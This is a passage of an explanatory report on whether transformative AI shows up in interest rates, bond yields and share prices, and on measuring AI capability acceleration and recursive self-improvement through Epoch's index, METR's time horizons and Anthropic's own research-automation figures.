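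The theory has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem that the economist Philip Trammell described. If growth keeps bringing new products that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, so they would have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, because growth that lifts everyone equally wouldn't change that.

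Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution. If growth varies in a bell-shaped way around its average, the formula becomes:

real rate = ρ + θ × g − (θ²/2) × variance of growth

With θ at 1, this cancels the effect of one extra percentage point of expected growth only if the standard deviation of growth rises to about 14 percentage points. Unless θ is well above 1, uncertainty would have to be very large to hide an expected acceleration.

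Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) also objects that owners of capital keep little of the gain from fundamental innovations such as printing, and that real rates have fallen over the centuries despite periods of high productivity growth. But if the gains go to consumers instead, consumers will still expect to be richer and so save less. Chow and colleagues suggest that the long decline in rates is partly due to governments becoming safer borrowers. Estimated real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared default.

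### Can investors profit from expecting faster growth?

Interest rates might stay low because few traders expect transformative AI, and those who do may see no way to profit from it. Money would be worthless after extinction and perhaps of little use in a world of abundance. A small group of convinced investors also has limited influence on a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Chow and colleagues reply that investors who disagree with the market can profit before AI arrives. They can bet that real rates will rise, and make money when other investors change their minds. Philanthropists who expect the same can borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Households don't have to foresee any of this, as long as professional investors do.

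Such a bet is risky, however. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment rises from 2 to 3 per cent, its price falls by 26 per cent, and an investor who has bet against it makes a large profit. But if the yield first falls to 1 per cent, the price rises by 35 per cent, and lenders may demand more collateral and force the investor to give up the position, even if the forecast later proves right. So although a profitable trade exists in principle, too few people may make it. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, still treats the fact that interest rates don't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations as something to explain.

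Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to expected growth. The economist Lukasz Rachel (2025) estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances fade. With θ at 1, a fall of that size would hide the effect of a five-point rise in expected growth.

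Many estimates of the American natural rate of interest have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, and commentators usually attribute the rise to government debt and AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this with an event study, which measures how prices move when news arrives. They found that the rise is not explained by news about fiscal policy, AI or monetary policy. In July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of transformation, but nobody has shown that AI is why the rate is high.

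### How learning delays the rise

Investors can push up interest rates only after they expect faster growth. In the model by Edge and colleagues, rates rise quickly if everyone recognises an acceleration at once. But if long-run growth rises by one percentage point and people must infer the change from productivity figures using a Kalman filter, long-term real rates rise gradually over the following decade.

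With the rule's gain of 0.115, and θ set to 1 as in their model, a long-term rate that follows the estimated trend rises by about 0.1 points one year after a one-point increase in trend growth, 0.5 points after five years and 0.7 after ten. If investors estimate the trend only from productivity figures, bond yields add no information to those figures. Markets can give an earlier signal only if investors also learn from other sources, such as their knowledge of the technology.

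The late 1990s fit the model with learning reasonably well. Yields on US inflation-linked bonds, first issued in 1997, rose gradually. Forecasters' long-run expectations of real rates hardly changed until they fell in the 2001 recession. Edge and colleagues caution that government budgets and the business cycle also affected rates in those years.

Forecasters have not always connected growth with interest rates as the theory predicts. Kishor compares forecasters' ten-year productivity forecasts with the real rates implied by their forecasts of bond yields and inflation. Before 2010 the correlation was −0.54, so forecasters tended to expect lower real rates when they expected higher productivity growth. From 2011 it was +0.61. Kishor suggests that years of very low interest rates, and the debate about their causes, made forecasters think harder about the connection.

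Both correlations come from a few slow-moving annual series, so the negative one may reflect only two unrelated trends. The latest revisions have the expected sign and a plausible size. Between 2023 and early 2026, the productivity forecast rose by 0.5 points and the implied real rate rose by 0.7 points, from 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. If higher expected productivity growth explained the whole rise in the real rate, θ would be 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

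High interest rates are harder to interpret than a change in rates. According to the economics newsletter The Overshoot, American rates were higher in the late-1990s boom than they have been recently, both in absolute terms and relative to economic conditions. Investors may now expect slower growth than they did then, or the other forces Rachel describes may have lowered rates since.

### Bond yields around AI releases

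In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked directly for the effect of AI news. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. An earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found a similar fall with a different set of companies.

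To judge whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number in each year. They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later around the release. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

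| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 followed by earlier forecasts | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 followed by later forecasts | 98% | 74% |

Yields fell mainly around releases that suggested faster progress. The direction of this result holds when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three releases or control for other economic news. But 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, so every trading day of that year is within 30 trading days of a release. The comparison using the shorter window is therefore more convincing. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of drawing random dates, gives weaker results.

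On the simplest reading of the Ramsey formula, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of catastrophe. If θ is 2, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. That is most of the normal American growth rate, and Andrews and Farboodi find such large changes surprising.

Alternatively, AI could make the country richer while making many savers poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The owners of risky assets receive most of the gains, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to consume less in future, so they save more and accept lower returns. Ricardo Caballero proposes that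 interest rates could also fall because AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain.

Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had risen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. The gains could still have gone to privately held companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that investors see government debt as safer because faster growth would improve the government's finances. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no strong pattern. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond manager PIMCO, attributes about half the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That half need not reflect any change in expected growth.

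The result may also depend on the choice of releases. All the companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample kept their leading models closed, so customers could use them only through each company's own services. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. The combined effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed releases alone.

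Andrews and Farboodi make a good case that bond investors respond to AI progress. But if good news about AI can lower real rates, an observer cannot use low rates to infer that investors expect ordinary growth.

### Why share prices are ambiguous

Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value those profits. By the formula in the previous section, dividend ÷ (r − g), a share with a $3 dividend is worth $100 if investors require a return r of 5 per cent and expect dividend growth g of 2 per cent.

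Now suppose that expected growth in both consumption and dividends rises by one percentage point, and r rises as the Ramsey formula implies. If θ is 1, the two changes cancel and the share is still worth $100. If θ is 0.5, it is worth $120, and if θ is 2, it is worth $75. Investors who expect the same acceleration could therefore value shares very differently.

Fear of extinction would raise interest rates but lower share prices. Existing companies may also lose business to new ones that are not yet listed. But investors might buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI's effects on the rest of their income. The economist Andrew Chen has explored this motive, which could raise prices even if investors were pessimistic about the wider economy.

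### Detecting explosive prices

The econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a test in 2015 that detects explosive price growth while it is happening. It usually examines the ratio of share prices to dividends, and in simplified form estimates:

change in ratio = a + b × previous ratio + random error

If b is zero, the ratio wanders at random. If b is negative, it tends to return to an average. If b is positive, its increases get larger as it rises, which the test classifies as explosive.

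Each month, the analyst fits the equation to every stretch of data that ends in that month and meets a minimum length. The recommended minimum is 40 months for a record of 400. The analyst then compares the strongest evidence for a positive b with a threshold based on the strongest evidence found in simulated random series, which accounts for the search over many starting dates. An explosive episode begins when the evidence rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below.

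Phillips, Shi and Yu applied the test to American share prices from 1871 to 2010. It detected the dot-com boom from late 1995, about when productivity growth revived and more than four years before forecasters sharply raised their estimates. But it also detected an explosive episode in 1986–87, which ended in a crash. That was a false alarm as a marker of acceleration, because productivity growth stayed slow for several more years.

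The test cannot distinguish a bubble from a real boom, because changing expectations about growth can produce the same pattern. Suppose r stays at 5 per cent while investors raise their estimate of long-run dividend growth by a quarter of a point each year, from 2 to 4 per cent. The ratio of price to next year's dividend triples from 33 to 100 in eight years, and its annual increase climbs from 9 to 25 per cent. The ratio follows this path whether dividends afterwards grow by 4 per cent a year, as investors expected, or by only 2 per cent, in which case shares were worth a third of their final price.

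## Is AI progress accelerating, and how can one tell?

AI models' scores on capability tests began rising faster in 2024, according to several measures. Researchers disagree about whether progress has sped up again since then. In November 2026 an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. Figures for the whole industry show a smaller speed-up or none.

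### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one index, with a formula of this kind:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

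C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and models 10, 20 and 30 points stronger score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Equal gains in capability add less and less to the score, so steady progress would look like a slowdown on this benchmark alone. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is at 130 points and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, is at 150.

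The index is roughly logarithmic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how scores rise with the computing power used in training, and its estimate implies about 15 more points for every tenfold increase. A constant number of points a year is therefore exponential growth, and a rise in that number is an acceleration. Without better methods, a developer would need 3.4 times as much computing power each year to gain 8 points a year, and ten times as much to gain 15.

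### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, took the best score achieved by each date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of 90 per cent.

Epoch chose the date that fitted best, so the break has to pass a stricter test than if the date had been fixed in advance. The growth rate before the break is also poorly known, because Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the best model of December 2021 was 4 points weaker than estimated, growth before the break was nearly 10 points a year and the speed-up was about 55 per cent. METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, also points to a speed-up in 2024, but of only 40 per cent and at a different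 date, in October.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the data up to a certain date and checked how well each predicted the following six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This is a better test because a curve that bends only to fit past noise should predict badly.

They applied this test to four measures. A single straight line predicted poorly for three of them: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting one line to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and another to the other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

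This ties the break to a known change in technology, which makes it more believable than a bend in a curve alone. But Epoch drew the distinction after the speed-up was visible, and developers changed other things in the same few months, notably making heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for correct answers.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in trend. The three measures that did show acceleration rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

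### One step or a continuing rise?

Growth in the index since 2024 looks more like a one-time increase in the rate than a continuing acceleration. The index rose by an average of 8 points a year in the period centred on early 2023 and 15 points a year in the period centred on early 2025. If the rate had risen steadily from 8 to 15 and kept rising at the same pace, it would have averaged about 17 between September 2024 and September 2026. Epoch's estimate for that period, published in September 2026, is 14.

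More recent growth is harder to judge because a single model's score is uncertain by several points. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the best score rose at about 16 points a year. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers more than five months of progress at that pace. If both scores in a one-year comparison are that uncertain, the growth rate could be wrong by about 5 points a year in either direction. In April, Epoch's researchers also found that several curves with a continually rising growth rate predicted almost as well as the two straight lines.

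Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the faster growth might be temporary, because developers were expanding expensive new methods from a very low base. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 per cent of a training budget and its share grows tenfold each year, it will take up the whole budget after two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. Progress would be unusually fast during those two years and then slow down. Popst also observed that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI tools gave researchers much help with programming. If he is right, AI-assisted research can't explain the break of 2024, although it could explain a later one.

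### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

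METR's table from that month gives three doubling times for the horizon of the best models, depending on where the trend begins.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth sped up in 2024, the trend since 2019 understates the current rate, because most of its data come from the slower period. The trend since 2024 avoids this problem but uses fewer models, so it is more sensitive to errors in each one. If models appear at a steady pace, halving the period makes the error in the estimated growth rate about 2.8 times as large.

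Suppose the true doubling time is constant at 122 days, or three doublings a year. Suppose also that six record-setting models appear each year and that each measured horizon is typically wrong by a factor of 1.4. An estimate of the doubling time from two years of data would then fall between about 104 and 146 days in 95 per cent of cases. With one year of data, the range is about 83 to 230 days, which includes all three of METR's estimates even though the true doubling time never changed.

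Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with the new one, equivalent to tenfold and 17-fold growth per year. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

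By mid-2026 the best models could complete too many of METR's tasks for it to measure their time horizons reliably. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In May it could report only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That lower bound is three times the figure for Opus 4.5, an increase that takes less than five months with a doubling time of 89 days. The series therefore can't show whether growth sped up again in 2026.

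### When would AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A lasting acceleration is more likely if AI speeds up the research that improves AI. People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that some use the term for any such feedback and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues ask more precisely whether progress would still accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

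Their basic model has two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power is needed to reach a given capability, C. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε₁ + (ε₂ × ε₃) > 1

Each ε gives the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. ε₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the yearly improvement in algorithms, and it is usually well below one because the easiest discoveries come first. ε₃ is the effect of better algorithms on capability, and ε₂ is the effect of capability on that yearly improvement. The threshold is one because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If the level rises by 1 per cent, the improvement must rise by more than 1 per cent for the growth rate to increase.

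To apply the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. With capability measured on Epoch's index, the last term is about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional index point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

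The observed effect looks smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even if it were accurate, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point. They conclude that progress did not sustain its own acceleration over this period, although the effect per point is probably growing.

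Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 per cent per point, the loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the threshold strength. Each unit of progress then leads to another 0.6 units, those to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, the model implies that progress eventually settles at 2.5 times its old rate. With a loop at half the threshold strength, the rate would double and then stop rising. A measured doubling could therefore be either a one-off step or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

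The loop can also weaken as it runs. If training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects AI agents to do best where testing ideas takes few resources, such as finding better instructions for an existing model. Testing a change to the first and largest stage of training takes many resources, so human judgement matters more there. Researchers may also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", but they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

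### What the companies report about themselves

Most evidence about the loop's strength comes from companies' own reports. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude models lead under human supervision. The table adds figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff polls and OpenAI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Basis |
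|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | Below 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 in 2021–24 (baseline) | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's records |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic's own comparison |
| Productivity with AI, as a multiple of productivity without it | About 6, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12, autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff's own estimates |
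| Share of research computing power used for AI coding | 1 (baseline) | 100, six months later, July 2026 | OpenAI's records |

All five figures have risen quickly, but none measures the speed of research. If the 26 per cent of work that the index counts as led by Claude took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35 per cent faster. AI also helps with the remaining work.

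The index is also a poor basis for forecasts. A straight line through its two values reaches 50 per cent in about February 2027, while an S-curve reaches it in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

Code output is a better-documented measure, but research output need not rise in proportion to it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that eight times as much code implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may well write less concise code than people do.

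Staff estimates are the weakest evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such gains. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

Even taken literally, the newest staff estimates may not meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. That condition requires research effort to grow by 15 per cent per index point, which would double it in five points. Estimated productivity doubled between Mythos 5, released in June, and a model that Anthropic finished in the autumn. If capability was rising by 30 points a year, twice the public rate, the newer model was at least 7 points stronger, so estimated productivity grew by at most about 10 per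 cent per point.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. They found that scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

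The result depends on how METR analysed the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4. The difference may be because earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

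METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

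Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic staff estimated twelve, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The agreement gives her argument some support but does not strongly confirm it, since her figure could easily be off by a factor of two and theirs comes from informal polls.

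Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that it had already exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

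In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule that takes effect at an exact figure therefore leaves the company to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

### Has the rate risen, or only the level?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, although Amodei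 used his claim to argue for slower development.

That month, Ramez Naam disputed the idea in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He argued that AI had become more capable but was not improving faster, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index supports his argument, since it grew no faster between 2024 and 2026 than just after the April 2024 break.

METR's later finding is the best evidence on the other side, and the two can be reconciled. METR included unreleased Anthropic models, which the public index leaves out. On thezvi's account, someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A company can also improve faster than the industry by catching up with it. If Anthropic had started five points behind the best model and drawn level within a year, it would have gained 20 points while the frontier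 gained 15, or 1.33 times as fast.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. One year of faster growth is too little to tell whether the rate is still rising. A further speed-up from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old rate would fall within the present margin of error. There is strong evidence for a step up in the rate of progress in 2024 and moderate evidence for a second one at Anthropic, but continued acceleration is still a prediction.

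### Why capability could accelerate without output

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, the condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at making programs run faster, a task whose results a computer can check, and still improve slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. Better algorithms might eventually help with that work too, but the model does not require it.

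The measures of capability share this limitation. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that the models it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A time horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for two working days.

Even where AI is useful, firms have to adopt it and reorganise around it, which took decades with electricity. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. A gain that small, lasting three years, would not show up in national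 figures with the annual noise of 1.5 percentage points assumed throughout this report.

The AI companies' revenue responds sooner, but their combined growth rate can rise even when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of total revenue, grows tenfold every year. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

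If AI does not raise economic output, its capabilities may eventually stop accelerating for lack of money. Suppose a country spends 2 per cent of its output on AI equipment and doubles that spending each year while output stays the same. After four years it would be spending 32 per cent of its output on the equipment. AI would have to start raising output well before then to keep improving at the same pace, unless better algorithms made up for slower growth in computing power.
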